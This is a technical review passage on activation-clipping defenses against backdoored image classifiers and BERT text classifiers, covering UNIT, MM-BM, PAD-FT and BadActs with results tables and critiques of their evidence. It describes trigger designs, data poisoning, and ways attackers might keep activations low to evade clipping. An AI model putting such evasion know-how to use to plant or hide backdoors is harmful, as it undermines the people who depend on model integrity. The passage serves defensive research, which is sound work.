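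The large accuracy loss at $Z=1.5$ occurs because the bounds clip many activations on clean images. If each of a ResNet-18's roughly 4,800 filters produced one normally distributed value per image, about 320 values (6.7%) would typically exceed their bounds. Clipping would change each value only slightly, but together the changes would distort the input to later layers. At $Z=3.5$, the same calculation gives about one clipped value per image. Accuracy still fell by around two points, probably because real activations have longer tails than a normal distribution and each feature map contains many values.

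Cheng and colleagues describe the uniform rule as a percentile, such as the 98th, which they equate with $Z=3$. For a normal distribution, $Z=3$ is close to the 99.9th percentile, and the 98th is near $Z=2$. The discrepancy doesn't change their conclusion, because neither the setting below $Z=2$ nor the one above it combined a low ASR with high accuracy.

Even the uniform rule gives every neuron its own bound, because means and standard deviations differ, but it ignores how much clean accuracy depends on the top of each neuron's range. Two neurons can have the same mean and standard deviation, while clean accuracy depends on the high values of only one of them. A learned bound can clip much more of the other neuron's range.

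### How UNIT tightens the bounds

The defender has 5% of the clean training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. UNIT uses 2,000 of them, $D_t$, to adjust the bounds and holds back 500 to measure accuracy. It minimizes

$$L(Z)=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t}L_{CE}\big(\bar f(x;Z),y\big)+\alpha\sum_i z_i,$$

where $Z$ again stands for all the bounds $z_i$ and $L_{CE}$ for cross-entropy. The algorithm has five steps:

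1. Set every bound to the neuron's clean mean plus four standard deviations, and set $\alpha$ to 0.001.
2. Change the bounds by one step of gradient descent on $L$.
3. Measure the clipped network's accuracy on the held-out images. If it has fallen by more than the allowed 2 points, halve $\alpha$. Otherwise double it.
4. If the loss of accuracy is within the limit and the sum of the bounds is the smallest so far, save the bounds.
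5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 50 times in all, and use the saved bounds.

The penalty pushes every bound down with the same force, $\alpha$. For a fixed $\alpha$, a bound stops falling when lowering it slightly further would increase the cross-entropy by $\alpha$ times the decrease. A neuron whose high values matter for clean images therefore keeps a high bound. As in MM-BM, a bound that clean images never reach keeps falling.

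*UNIT* does not cite MM-BM, but the two methods are close relatives. As Wang and colleagues had defined it in 2022, MM-BM already learned a bound for each neuron and adjusted the strength of its penalty according to clean accuracy. UNIT differs in five main ways:

| | MM-BM | UNIT |
|---|---|---|
| What the bounds must preserve | the original logits | correct labels, through cross-entropy |
| Penalty | length of each layer's list of bounds | sum of all bounds |
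| Starting bounds | far above normal activations | clean mean plus four standard deviations |
| Where it measures accuracy | on the images that set the bounds | on held-out images |
| Layers clipped on CIFAR-10 | three | all |

MM-BM's penalty pushes on a layer's bounds in proportion to their size, while UNIT's pushes on every bound with the same force $\alpha$. For two bounds of 3 and 4, whose Euclidean norm is 5, MM-BM's forces are $0.6\lambda$ and $0.8\lambda$. UNIT can also set a different bound at each position in a convolutional filter's feature map, whereas MM-BM sets one for the whole map. In the first layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, that would mean 65,536 bounds instead of 64. So many bounds can overfit a small clean set, which makes the held-out images more important.

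The tightening may do less than the description suggests. UNIT changes the bounds with Adam, an optimizer that seldom moves a value by much more than its step size in one update. With the standard step size of 0.001, ten updates lower a bound by about 0.01. Yet when Cheng and colleagues tested a blended trigger, ten steps reduced the ASR from 100% to 5.5%, and 50 steps reduced it only to 4.9%. Even if each step was a full pass through the 2,000 images in batches of 128, ten steps would lower a bound by only about 0.16. The starting bounds therefore probably caused most of this drop in ASR. The tightening seems to have mattered more against DFST, since even the somewhat lower bounds at $Z=3.5$ left an ASR of 20%.

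### Fourteen attacks and two that got through

Cheng and colleagues compared UNIT with seven other repairs on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and the same 5% of clean data for every method. The attacks included three kinds of trigger that earlier clipping papers had not tested. The first is an Instagram photo filter. The second, DFST, gives images a sunny look and uses extra training to stop the network from relying on simple cues such as color. The third, Adap-Blend, trains the network so that clean and triggered images look more alike in its inner layers. Among the repairs, SEAM trains the network on random labels until it forgets both its ordinary task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the correct labels. The table gives the ASR, in percent, for nine of the 14 attacks.

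| Attack | No defense | Fine-Pruning | SEAM | Best of the seven others | UNIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet patch | 100.0 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 (Neural Cleanse) | 0.8 |
| Clean-label | 98.5 | 3.7 | 23.0 | 1.8 (Neural Cleanse) | 1.1 |
| Input-specific | 98.0 | 82.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 (Neural Cleanse) | 1.0 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 (Neural Cleanse) | 1.2 |
| WaNet | 99.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 (deletion by weight sensitivity) | 2.4 |
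| Reflection | 99.3 | 84.5 | 21.4 | 21.4 (SEAM) | 6.6 |
| Instagram filter | 99.6 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 5.1 (deletion by weight sensitivity) | 5.0 |
| DFST | 99.8 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 6.2 (I-BAU) | 4.0 |
| Adap-Blend | 82.8 | 31.4 | 24.2 | 18.3 (Neural Cleanse) | 15.0 |

Across the 14 attacks, UNIT reduced the average ASR from 98.4% to 3.2%. SEAM came second with 8.1%, and the other methods left averages between 13% and 28%. UNIT had the lowest ASR for ten of the attacks, by a small margin for most of them and a large one for the reflection trigger. Its main strength is that it never failed badly on these attacks, whereas every other method left an ASR above 20% on at least one of them.

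Average clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.8%, slightly more than the 2 points allowed. The loss exceeded the limit in 11 of the 14 networks and reached 2.8 points in a ResNet-18 without a backdoor. With 500 held-out images, the accuracy estimate can easily be off by a point, and the algorithm saves the tightest bounds that happen to pass.

UNIT did much worse against two newer clean-label attacks. It lowered the ASR of NARCISSUS from 95.5% to 38.0% and that of COMBAT from 88.7% to 48.6%. The five recent repairs that Cheng and colleagues tried on the same networks left even higher ASRs, between 41% and 85%. UNIT had reduced the ASRs of two older clean-label attacks to below 2%, so correct labels alone can't explain the difficulty. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the new attacks change activations too subtly for the bounds to catch, but they did not measure the activations.

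The results are harder to compare with those of MM-BM and MMAC because the 14 attacks don't include the chessboard trigger, which MM-BM missed, and Cheng and colleagues don't report PACC. The missing PACC matters because in the 2023 tests a low ASR sometimes came with many wrong labels.

They also don't report how much results vary between networks. Against a blended trigger, the standard settings left an ASR of 1.2% in the main comparison and 4.9% in the test of different step sizes. Differences of a few percentage points between methods may therefore mean little.

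### What changes the result

The choice of layers made the largest difference. Cheng and colleagues clipped only the first two layers, only the last two, or all layers, and measured the attack success rate for six attacks. They also tested setting activations above the bound to zero instead of to the bound.

| Attack | All layers | First two | Last two | All layers, set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
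| BadNet patch | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Trojaning | 2.2 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Reflection | 6.6 | 74.8 | 8.0 | 23.9 |
| Instagram filter | 5.0 | 78.4 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| DFST | 4.0 | 76.6 | 34.8 | 8.6 |
| Adap-Blend | 15.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 39.9 |
| Average | 5.6 | 52.8 | 18.6 | 15.2 |

Clipping two early layers was enough to stop the patch trigger but almost useless against triggers that change the whole picture. This makes it more plausible that MM-BM missed the chessboard pattern partly because it clipped only early layers, although nobody has shown this. Clipping at only one end of the network was not enough to stop DFST or Adap-Blend, which suggests that these backdoors work through many layers. In their defense for spiking networks, Li, Liu and colleagues also put bounds in every block, to catch both patterns in the pixels and patterns in the features that later layers compute.

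Setting a neuron's activation to zero when it exceeds the bound led to a higher ASR for every attack than clipping it to the bound, even though zeroing removes more of a trigger's effect. This is probably because clean images sometimes exceed the bounds too. Zeroing those activations does more harm than clipping them, so UNIT has to leave the bounds higher to stay within the accuracy limit. This is good evidence that ordinary classification uses these neurons, as the hybrid-neuron argument requires.

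With fewer clean images, UNIT still worked against most attacks. With 500 images, the average ASR was 5.9% and the accuracy 89.4%. With 50 images, or five per class, the average ASR was 8.4% and the accuracy 87.6%. The main exception was Adap-Blend, whose ASR rose from 15% with 2,500 images to 48% with 500 and 59% with 50.

Changing the allowed loss of accuracy had less effect. With the limit almost at zero, UNIT reduced the ASR of the Trojaning backdoor to 4.0% and the actual loss was 0.65 points. Raising the limit to 10 points reduced the ASR only to 1.1%. But the Trojaning attacker optimizes the trigger to produce large activations, so a loose bound should work better against this attack than against others.

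The number of poisoned training images had little effect on how well UNIT worked. Even when the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the images, UNIT reduced the ASR to 1.4% for the patch, 0.1% for the blended trigger and 4.1% for WaNet.

Cheng and colleagues also tested UNIT against the BadNet patch after replacing the ReLU with each of seven other functions. With five of them, the ASR after UNIT was between 1.0% and 1.6%. One of the five was the LeakyReLU, for which Wang and colleagues had added a lower bound in 2023 without testing whether it was necessary. UNIT uses only upper bounds, and its ASR with the LeakyReLU was 1.0%, so upper bounds can be enough for this trigger even when activations can also become very negative.

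The other two functions, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, never exceed 1. UNIT left 5.3% and 6.0% with them, somewhat more than with the rest. A trigger can't produce very large activations in such a network, but it can push a neuron from 0.3 to 0.9, for example, and a bound at 0.5 would remove most of that increase.

Cheng and colleagues report that UNIT also reduced ASRs to near zero for most attacks on six convolutional designs and four datasets. They also put bounds on every attention layer of a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how each patch relates to the others. This reduced the ASR of the BadNet attack from 100% to 5.8% and accuracy from 98.4% to 95.2%. The repair takes about 20 seconds for a ResNet-18, and the repaired network runs about 2.5% more slowly. The released code defaults to 300 steps and an allowed accuracy loss of 3 points, while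 the paper uses 50 steps and 2 points.

### What the activation plots can show

Cheng and colleagues based UNIT on a comparison of neuron activations on clean and triggered images. They examined the 12th layer of a clean ResNet-18 and of 11 backdoored ones, each with a different attack. For each network, they selected the 1% of neurons in that layer that mattered most for its output on triggered images and plotted their activations in two dimensions. Activations for clean and triggered images were clearly separated in all 11 backdoored networks but not in the clean one.

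To select the neurons they used SHAP, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs. As *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) defines it, an input's SHAP value is the change in the expected output when that input becomes known, averaged over all orders in which the inputs could become known. Here the "inputs" are the neurons of the 12th layer. For a linear model, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) gives a simple rule, which is that the SHAP value is the weight times the distance from the mean:

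$$\phi_j=w_j\,(h_j-\mu_j).$$

The later layers of a ResNet aren't linear, but the formula still shows the problem with this selection. If the mean comes from clean images, a neuron that stays at that mean on triggered images scores zero, however large its weight. It can score highly only if the trigger changes its activation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the same effect in images, where pixels that match the baseline get no credit. Cheng and colleagues therefore found a difference between clean and triggered images in neurons they had chosen by a measure that rewards such a difference.

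The SHAP selection also can't show that the backdoor depends on only a few neurons. Suppose a trigger acts on 1,000 neurons, each connected to the target logit with a weight of 0.8. It raises the activations of ten neurons by 0.3 and those of the other 990 by 0.06. SHAP would pick the ten, and a plot of them would show the trigger's strongest effects on individual neurons. But together they add only 2.4 to the target logit, while the rest add about 47.5. Restoring the clean activations of only the top 1% would show whether the attack depends on them.

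The clean network is a useful control because it shows that a patch alone doesn't produce the separation. But it doesn't solve the selection problem, because the patch hardly influences a clean network's output and SHAP therefore selects neurons that respond to the rest of the image.

Another limitation is that the plots can show that clean and triggered images differ, but not which have the higher activations. Cheng and colleagues made the plots with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most and uses them as axes. The sign of each axis is arbitrary. If a trigger raises two neurons from 1 to 5, PCA puts the clean images at −2.8 and the triggered ones at 2.8, or the other way round. If the trigger lowers both neurons from 5 to 1, the same two plots are possible.

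The plot also can't show that any neuron leaves its clean range. In a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the 12th convolutional layer has 256 feature maps of 8 by 8 values, or 16,384 values in total, and 1% of these is about 164. If a trigger raised each of those 164 values by one standard deviation, and they varied independently, most would still have ordinary values. But the shifts would add up along one direction, separating clean and triggered inputs by $\sqrt{164}\approx 12.8$ standard deviations. The plot would then show two distant clusters, even though a cap just above the clean range would do almost nothing.

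Cheng and colleagues state that the activations were significantly greater on triggered images, and they may have seen this in the values themselves, but *UNIT* gives no averages or ranges for individual neurons. Its plots also leave out NARCISSUS and COMBAT, the two attacks for which the premise seems most doubtful.

The repair results are better evidence that backdoor activations are large. An upper bound can only lower a neuron's activation, so if the bounds stop the trigger and leave accuracy almost unchanged, the trigger must depend on activations above them. The evidence is strongest where the bounds stayed loose, as with the blended trigger after ten small steps. Where UNIT tightened the bounds further, some of the activations it clipped may have been within the clean range. Because UNIT bounds every neuron, its success doesn't show how many neurons a backdoor uses.

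In the ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues studied, filters that mattered for the backdoor had their strongest connections to similar filters in the layer before. They suggest that this amplifies the trigger's effect from layer to layer. If so, a cap in one layer would also weaken what the next layer receives, which may partly explain why clipping every layer worked best.

### PAD-FT: finding clean images in a poisoned training set

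All these methods need trusted clean data. Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *PAD-FT*, consider a defender who has none but has the poisoned training data. Their method computes a loss for every training image and keeps the images with the lowest loss in each class, 2,500 in total, assuming that the network is most confident about clean images. It then learns bounds with MM-BM's objective and retrains only the last layer of the network.

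The assumption is questionable, because networks can be very confident about poisoned images too. If the attacker poisons 10% of CIFAR-10 at random, more than half of the images with the target label carry the trigger. Xu and colleagues found that selecting too many images lowered accuracy and raised the ASR, probably because more of them were poisoned. But a selection of 2,500 images worked about as well as a clean set. The table shows results for 10% poisoning, with the ASR followed by the clean accuracy.

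| Dataset and trigger | No defense | MM-BM, clean set | Clipping, selected images | PAD-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNet patch | 93.8 / 91.8 | 28.1 / 87.3 | 28.1 / 83.3 | 6.6 / 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 99.8 / 93.7 | 29.1 / 84.6 | 28.5 / 83.0 | 6.6 / 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 96.9 / 90.6 | 20.2 / 84.4 | 20.2 / 84.8 | 8.9 / 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet patch | 86.0 / 67.2 | 0.2 / 59.9 | 0.2 / 62.0 | 0.1 / 57.0 |
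| CIFAR-100, blended | 99.4 / 69.4 | 0.5 / 60.1 | 0.4 / 62.9 | 0.3 / 50.6 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 100.0 / 71.1 | 0.7 / 58.3 | 0.7 / 62.4 | 0.5 / 54.9 |

On CIFAR-10, clipping alone left an attack success rate (ASR) between 20% and 29%, and retraining the last layer removed most of what remained. On CIFAR-100, clipping had already stopped the attacks, and retraining mainly lowered accuracy. With the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, PAD-FT lost 19 points of accuracy in total, 12 of them during retraining.

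Clipping did much worse here against the BadNet patch on CIFAR-10 than in 2022, when the attacker poisoned about 1% of the images and MM-BM reduced the ASR to 1.8%. When Xu and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate from 10% to 5%, the ASR under MM-BM fell from 28% to 11%, so heavier poisoning may make the backdoor harder to clip. Under UNIT, however, the ASR of patch attacks stayed at about 1% for poisoning rates from 1% to 50%. The two teams used different variants of ResNet-18 and different training settings, and neither tested the other's method.

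## 2024: Text classifiers and bounds on both sides

UNIT and most other clipping methods for images only stop activations from rising too high. In the text classifiers that *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair, a neuron can leave its normal range in either direction, so the method sets both a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. *BadActs* also includes a detector that counts how many neurons are out of range. The detector's results give some indication of how many neurons a trigger disturbs, which the image experiments did not establish.

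### Triggers made of words, grammar and style

The simplest trigger for a text classifier is a rare word such as "cf" or "mn", which the attacker uses to poison some training texts, as with an image patch. A fixed sentence can also serve as the trigger. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai, Chen and Li, 2019), the best trigger sentence reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 95% with 100 poisoned texts, 1% of the training set. Accuracy on clean texts stayed close to the 84.5% of a model without a backdoor.

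A stray "cf" or an irrelevant sentence stands out, so a defender can find and delete it. Deletion doesn't work against the other two triggers that Yi and colleagues used, because the attacker rewrites the whole text. For the syntactic trigger, a paraphrasing program gives every triggered text the same grammatical structure, typically a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. "The film is dull" might become "When you watch it, the film is dull." For the style trigger, a program rewrites the text in the language of the Bible.

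Rewriting a sentence can also change its meaning. In *BITE* (2022), people rated how consistent the labels of triggered sentences were with their text. The sentences came from SST-2, a standard collection of movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. On a scale where 1 is best, the style trigger scored 0.80 and the syntactic trigger 0.62. If a negative review no longer sounds negative after rewriting, a model that labels it positive may be classifying it correctly.

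### Neurons without a floor

The classifiers were versions of BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT-base splits a text into words and word fragments, adds a special marker at the front, and passes them all through 12 blocks. Each block produces 768 numbers for the marker and 768 for each word or fragment, and these numbers are the "neurons" here. A classifier usually computes its answer from the marker's numbers after the last block.

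No ReLU follows them. Each block ends with layer normalization, which rescales the 768 numbers at each position:

$$h_j=\gamma_j\,\frac{s_j-m}{d}+\beta_j.$$

Here $s_j$ is the value before rescaling, $m$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of all 768 values, and $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants learned in training. Subtracting the mean makes many values negative, so a trigger can push a neuron's value far down as well as far up.

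Suppose a neuron's activation stays between −1.2 and 0.4 on clean texts, and its weight to the target logit is −0.8. If the trigger drives the activation to −6, the neuron adds 4.8 to the target logit. An upper bound doesn't change this, but a lower bound of −1.2 reduces the contribution to 0.96.

Another neuron might stay between −6 and −4 on clean texts and rise from −5 to −1 when the trigger appears. With a weight of 0.8, this adds 3.2 to the target logit. The activation is smaller in magnitude than on any clean text, but an upper bound of −4 would still reduce the added amount to 0.8.

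In *BadActs*, Yi and colleagues observed that triggers shift the activation distributions of some neurons. This claim is broader than the premise that triggers make activations too high, because it covers activations that move below their usual range as well as above it. Zheng and colleagues' batch-normalization test for image classifiers had already covered both directions.

Bounding activations on both sides makes the defense applicable to more triggers, but its success then reveals less about how an attack worked. An attack stopped by a ceiling alone must have needed high activations, while one stopped by an interval could have relied on activations that were too high, too low or a mixture of the two. Like the ceiling, the interval misses triggers that move many neurons slightly.

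### Why the penalty is on the width

Yi and colleagues adapted MM-BM's objective to learn a lower bound $a$ and an upper bound $z$ for each neuron from clean text. In outline, they minimize

$$C(a,z)+\lambda\,W(a,z),$$

where $C$ measures how much clipping disturbs the model on clean texts and $W$ measures the width of the intervals.

A penalty on the width of the range pulls the two bounds toward each other wherever the range lies. MM-BM's own penalty would not work here because it shrinks the absolute values of the bounds, which tightens an upper bound when activations are positive. For the neuron that stays between −6 and −4, it would push the upper bound from −4 toward zero and let the trigger raise the activation further.

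Each neuron's interval must also include its normal values for every class. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that neurons in language models often have a different typical value for each class of text, and that the values within a class form roughly a bell curve. If a neuron is near −2 on negative reviews and near 2 on positive ones, its interval has to include both values. A trigger that moves the neuron from −2 to 2 on a negative review makes the review look positive while keeping the neuron within its interval. Separate intervals for each class would prevent this, but the defender would need to know the true class to choose the right one.

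For this reason, clipping may have to act on a trigger before the model finishes turning it into an ordinary-looking answer. In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how far triggered texts lie from clean ones after each block of a backdoored BERT. The task was SST-2, and the target class was "positive". They report the AUROC, the probability that a random triggered text lies farther from the clean data than a random clean text does. A value of 50% is no better than chance.

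| Attack | Block 1 | Block 3 | Block 5 | Block 7 | Block 9 | Block 11 | Block 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 54.5 | 59.1 | 95.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fixed sentence | 50.0 | 49.1 | 52.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 75.2 |
| Rare word, only its embedding changed | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 93.6 | 78.6 |

With the fixed sentence, the triggered texts were indistinguishable from clean ones in the early blocks, stood out clearly in the later ones, and became much harder to tell apart in the last. By then, the model had probably placed many of them among the positive reviews. Bounds on only the first few blocks or only the last would miss such texts. The best block also varied between attacks, which is a good reason to put intervals on all 12 blocks.

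### Clipping only the suspicious texts

Clipping every text costs some accuracy, so Yi and colleagues first check whether a text looks abnormal. For each neuron $i$, they compute the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on clean texts. They then count the neurons that stay within three standard deviations of their mean on the new text:

$$N(x)=\sum_i \mathbf 1\big[\,|h_i(x)-\mu_i|\le 3\sigma_i\,\big].$$

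A count that is too low suggests that the text contains a trigger, and clipping applies only to such texts.

Each neuron outside its range lowers the detector's count by one, regardless of how far outside it is or whether it influences the answer. A neuron at 3.1 standard deviations therefore counts the same as one at 30, although the repair's clipping step pulls the second back much further. The detector's limits also come directly from the mean and standard deviation, while the repair learns its intervals by checking what clean texts need.

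MMDF, the 2023 framework for images, also flags suspicious inputs, but it has to clip their activations first. The count uses only the original model's activations, so it can flag a text on which clipping has no effect. In that case the repair fails even though the detection was correct.

In a task with two classes, a cruder defense is to return the other label whenever the detector flags a text and the model has answered with the attacker's label. This is always correct for a text that carries a trigger and came from the other class. But it would be wrong for most of the clean texts that the detector flags by mistake, many of which the clipped model still classifies correctly. With three or more classes, or an unknown target class, the defender needs the clipped model anyway.

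### What the intervals repaired

Yi and colleagues tested BERT-base on four datasets with all four triggers. They poisoned 20% of the training texts, far more than the roughly 1% in many of the image experiments. The detector's AUROC averaged 95.8% across these tests.

With the detector and the intervals together, the average ASR was 23.9%, compared with 71.2% for AttDef, an earlier defense that tries to find and mask the words responsible for the attacker's label. The improvement is large, but half of the triggers in the average have no particular word to mask, which puts a word-based defense at a disadvantage.

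The ASR of 23.9% is much higher than the 3.2% that UNIT achieved on images, but not all of it is due to a failure to remove the backdoor. Poisoned-sample accuracy (PACC) averaged 73.7% for the repaired models and 85.1% for models that had never been attacked. Even without a backdoor, the unattacked models misclassified about 15% of the triggered texts, partly because the rewriting makes some texts odd or changes their meaning. The gap of about 11 percentage points between the repaired and unattacked models is therefore a fairer measure of what the defense failed to repair.

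Clean accuracy was 93.1% with the detector and 90.7% when every text went through the clipped model. However, if the detector misses a triggered text, clipping is not applied to it.

The averages don't show how much the results differ between triggers. On SST-2, the repaired model classified only about half of the texts with the syntactic trigger correctly, which is about what random guessing would achieve. *BadActs* gives both the ASR and the PACC for this trigger as 51.21%, but one figure must be a misprint, because with two classes every triggered text gets either the attacker's label or the true one, so the two must add up to 100%. The ASR should almost certainly be 48.79%, since only that value produces the reported average of 23.9%, and a PACC of 51.21% fits the average PACC.

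The detector shows the same divide between inserted and rewritten text. In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran it on their own backdoored BERT models for SST-2. Its AUROC was 99.1% for rare words and 99.5% for a fixed sentence, but 81.9% for Bible style and 72.8% for the syntactic template. Inserted words seem to push neurons out of range much more reliably than rewritten sentences do.

### A backdoor, or just an odd sentence?

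Unusual text can push a neuron's activation outside its clean range even in a model that was never trained on poisoned text. For example, a movie review written in the style of the Bible is unlike anything in the clean set, so it may produce unusual activations. The detector would then flag the review because of its style. That might be acceptable for a defender, but we would learn little from it about how backdoors work.

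Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) raised a similar doubt about attack success rates in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*. They tested models trained only on clean data with triggered texts. On SST-2, a clean BERT gave the target label to 25.5% of texts with the syntactic trigger, compared with 8.9% of texts with an inserted word. They attribute this to texts that are unlike the training data and texts whose true label changed when they were rewritten. A test based on word predictability classified 21.1% of texts rewritten in a poetry style as unlike the training data.

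If the same holds for the models that Yi and colleagues repaired, roughly half of the 48.79% that remained for the syntactic trigger on SST-2 may be unrelated to the backdoor. But the effect depends on the task. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the clean BERT gave the target label to only 3.8% of syntax-triggered texts in a dataset of offensive and inoffensive posts, and to 6.0% in one of news articles.

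Their figures for style are harder to accept. They report that a clean BERT gave the target label to 80% of the SST-2 texts in Bible style, and they conclude that the style attack hardly depends on a backdoor. In *BadActs*, a clean model misclassified only about 20% of such texts. The two results would agree if the 80% were the share of texts that the clean model classified correctly, though this is only a guess. The *BadActs* figure is more plausible, because a program meant to change only the style of a review is unlikely to turn four out of five negative reviews into positive ones.

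Several findings suggest that the displaced activations do reflect the backdoor, at least for inserted words. In tests by Hu and colleagues, rewritten texts were harder to detect than texts with an inserted rare word, even though rewriting changes almost all of the text and a rare word changes very little. If unusual text alone pushed activations out of range, the rewritten texts should have been easier to detect.

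The depth at which triggered texts become distinguishable supports the same conclusion. Hu and colleagues also built their own detector, based mainly on distance from clean data. For the syntactic trigger in BERT, its AUROC was 52.9% (close to chance) using the first six blocks and 83.6% using the last six. One might expect an odd sentence structure to show up fairly early, whereas an association between that structure and a label could develop later. This evidence is weak because the last blocks also contain most of what the model has learned about the task, and a sentence that is hard to classify could look unusual there too.

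A direct test would run the same triggered texts through a backdoored model and a model trained on clean data, then count the out-of-range neurons in each. Neurons that leave their range only in the backdoored model would be attributed to the backdoor. For style and syntax triggers, where the displacement is weakest and the texts are strangest, some of the out-of-range neurons could easily be due to the backdoor and others to the unusual text.

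### How many neurons move?

The large-activation premise also holds that only a few neurons carry the trigger's effect. The detector counts neurons, so its reported performance gives indirect evidence about this claim. Yi and colleagues did not measure it directly, so what follows is an inference.

If the detector reads one position in the text, it checks 12 × 768 = 9,216 block outputs. If these follow a Gaussian distribution, 0.27% of them, or about 25, should be out of range in a clean text, meaning more than three standard deviations from the mean. If a trigger pushed five more out of range, the count would rise to 30, which a defender could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

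How well the count separates texts with the trigger from clean texts depends on how much it varies between clean texts. If the outputs were independent, the count's standard deviation would be about 5. Five displaced outputs would then give an AUROC of 76%, and reaching 95.8% would take about 12. But a long or unusual text can push many of a language model's outputs out of range together, so the count probably varies a lot more. With a standard deviation of 50, five displaced outputs would give an AUROC of 53%, barely above chance, and reaching 95.8% would take about 120.

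| Standard deviation of the count on clean texts | AUROC with 5 displaced outputs | Displaced outputs needed for 95.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (independent outputs) | 76% | 12 |
| 50 (strongly related outputs) | 53% | 122 |

The detector's success therefore suggests that text triggers displace more than a handful of outputs, and possibly more than a hundred. But even 122 outputs are only 1.3% of the total, and whether that counts as "few" is partly subjective. It is much less than a shift of the whole network, though much more than the one or two neurons in the simplest examples of clipping.

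The starting figure of 25 depends on the Gaussian assumption. Haider and colleagues tested this assumption in Llama, a newer family of language models, by looking at each neuron's values within one class of text. Nearly every neuron passed, but the test tolerates a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the real and the Gaussian distribution, so it can't distinguish 0.27% of values lying far out from 1%. Their figures for kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, are more useful. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and the averages for five datasets were between 3.2 and 4.0. With a kurtosis of 4, Student's $t$, a common heavy-tailed distribution, would put nearly 70 outputs out of range instead of 25.

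Differences between classes have the opposite effect. Suppose a neuron's values have a standard deviation of 1 within each of two equally common classes, whose means are 4 apart. The standard deviation over both classes is about 2.2, so the detector's limits lie 6.7 from the overall mean, and clean texts almost never exceed them. If many neurons were like this, the normal count would be much lower than 25, and a few displaced neurons would be easier to notice. BERT may also differ from Llama in both respects.

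A more basic problem is that the detector could count the same disturbance 12 times. Each BERT block adds its result to its input, so a change in one of the 768 numbers tends to persist into the next block. If the trigger displaces a single number in the first block, that number could be out of range in all 12.

Layer normalization can also turn a few large changes into many smaller ones. Suppose the 768 values in one block have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises five of them from 0 to 10. The standard deviation rises to 1.28, so normalization shrinks all the other values by about 22%. A neuron that normally stays between 2.5 and 3.5 would drop from 3 to about 2.3, which is out of range, even though the trigger never acted on it directly. A high count of displaced neurons therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor that starts in very few of them.

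The Mahalanobis distances that Chen and colleagues measured can't settle the matter either. This distance measures deviations relative to how much the clean data vary. If the 768 outputs of a block were independent, its square would be the sum of the squared deviations, each in units of that output's standard deviation. One output at 20 standard deviations adds about 400 to this sum, as do 400 outputs that each shift by one. On clean text the sum is about 768 and usually varies by about 39, so both cases stand out equally. But the count of out-of-range neurons changes by one in the first case and by about eight in the second.

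One of their attacks, shown in the last row of the table above, creates no dedicated backdoor neurons. The attacker changes only the embedding of the trigger word, the list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the model, and leaves the weights of all the blocks unchanged. Triggered texts were still almost perfectly separable from clean ones after each of the first nine blocks, because the new embedding drives ordinary neurons to unusual values. Clipping could still work against such an attack, but pruning would have no dedicated backdoor neurons to delete.

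Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, found something similar in BERT models with ordinary backdoors. They took the lowest layers one at a time and set to zero the weights that had changed more than average during backdoor training. They did this for a trigger made of inserted words and for the syntactic trigger. Apart from the word embeddings, the changes in these layers were not strongly related to the backdoor. The test is imprecise, since many weights can change more than average, and it leaves out the upper layers, where the syntactic trigger was easiest to detect. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a few heavily altered neurons near the input carry the backdoor.

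## 2022 to 2026: Informed attackers and tests by other teams

Most of the backdoors described so far come from attackers who did not try to keep activations low. A backdoor may need the large activations that clipping relies on, or they may only be a by-product of ordinary training on poisoned data. If they are a by-product, an attacker who knows about clipping might be able to train the model to avoid them.

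### Necessary, or only usual?

A backdoor can work without large activations. With the chessboard trigger, Wang and colleagues found maximum activations only slightly above those of clean images, yet the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, even though it was not designed to hide its activations. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that attackers can spread a trigger's influence over many neurons or imitate the activation statistics of clean data. How practical these methods are depends on how much accuracy or reliability the attacker loses by using them.

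A backdoor that keeps a neuron within its clean range is likely to reduce accuracy on clean images. In the first section's example, a neuron with a weight of 8 flips the label by rising from 1.5 to 2.1, which is within its clean range. An ordinary image that also raises the neuron to 2.1 adds the same 4.8 to the target logit, so the network will mislabel some clean images. A backdoor that raises the neuron to 9 avoids these errors because no clean image raises it that high. The argument is weaker when many neurons share the effect, since clean images may rarely raise all of them together.

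Wang and colleagues trained five networks with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training image can influence the weights. This considerably reduced the maximum margins of all classes, but the target class still stood out enough for MM-BD to detect all five backdoors. The networks were poor classifiers, with a clean accuracy of 58%. The result also concerns margins, so it provides little evidence about activations.

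### Hiding the margin

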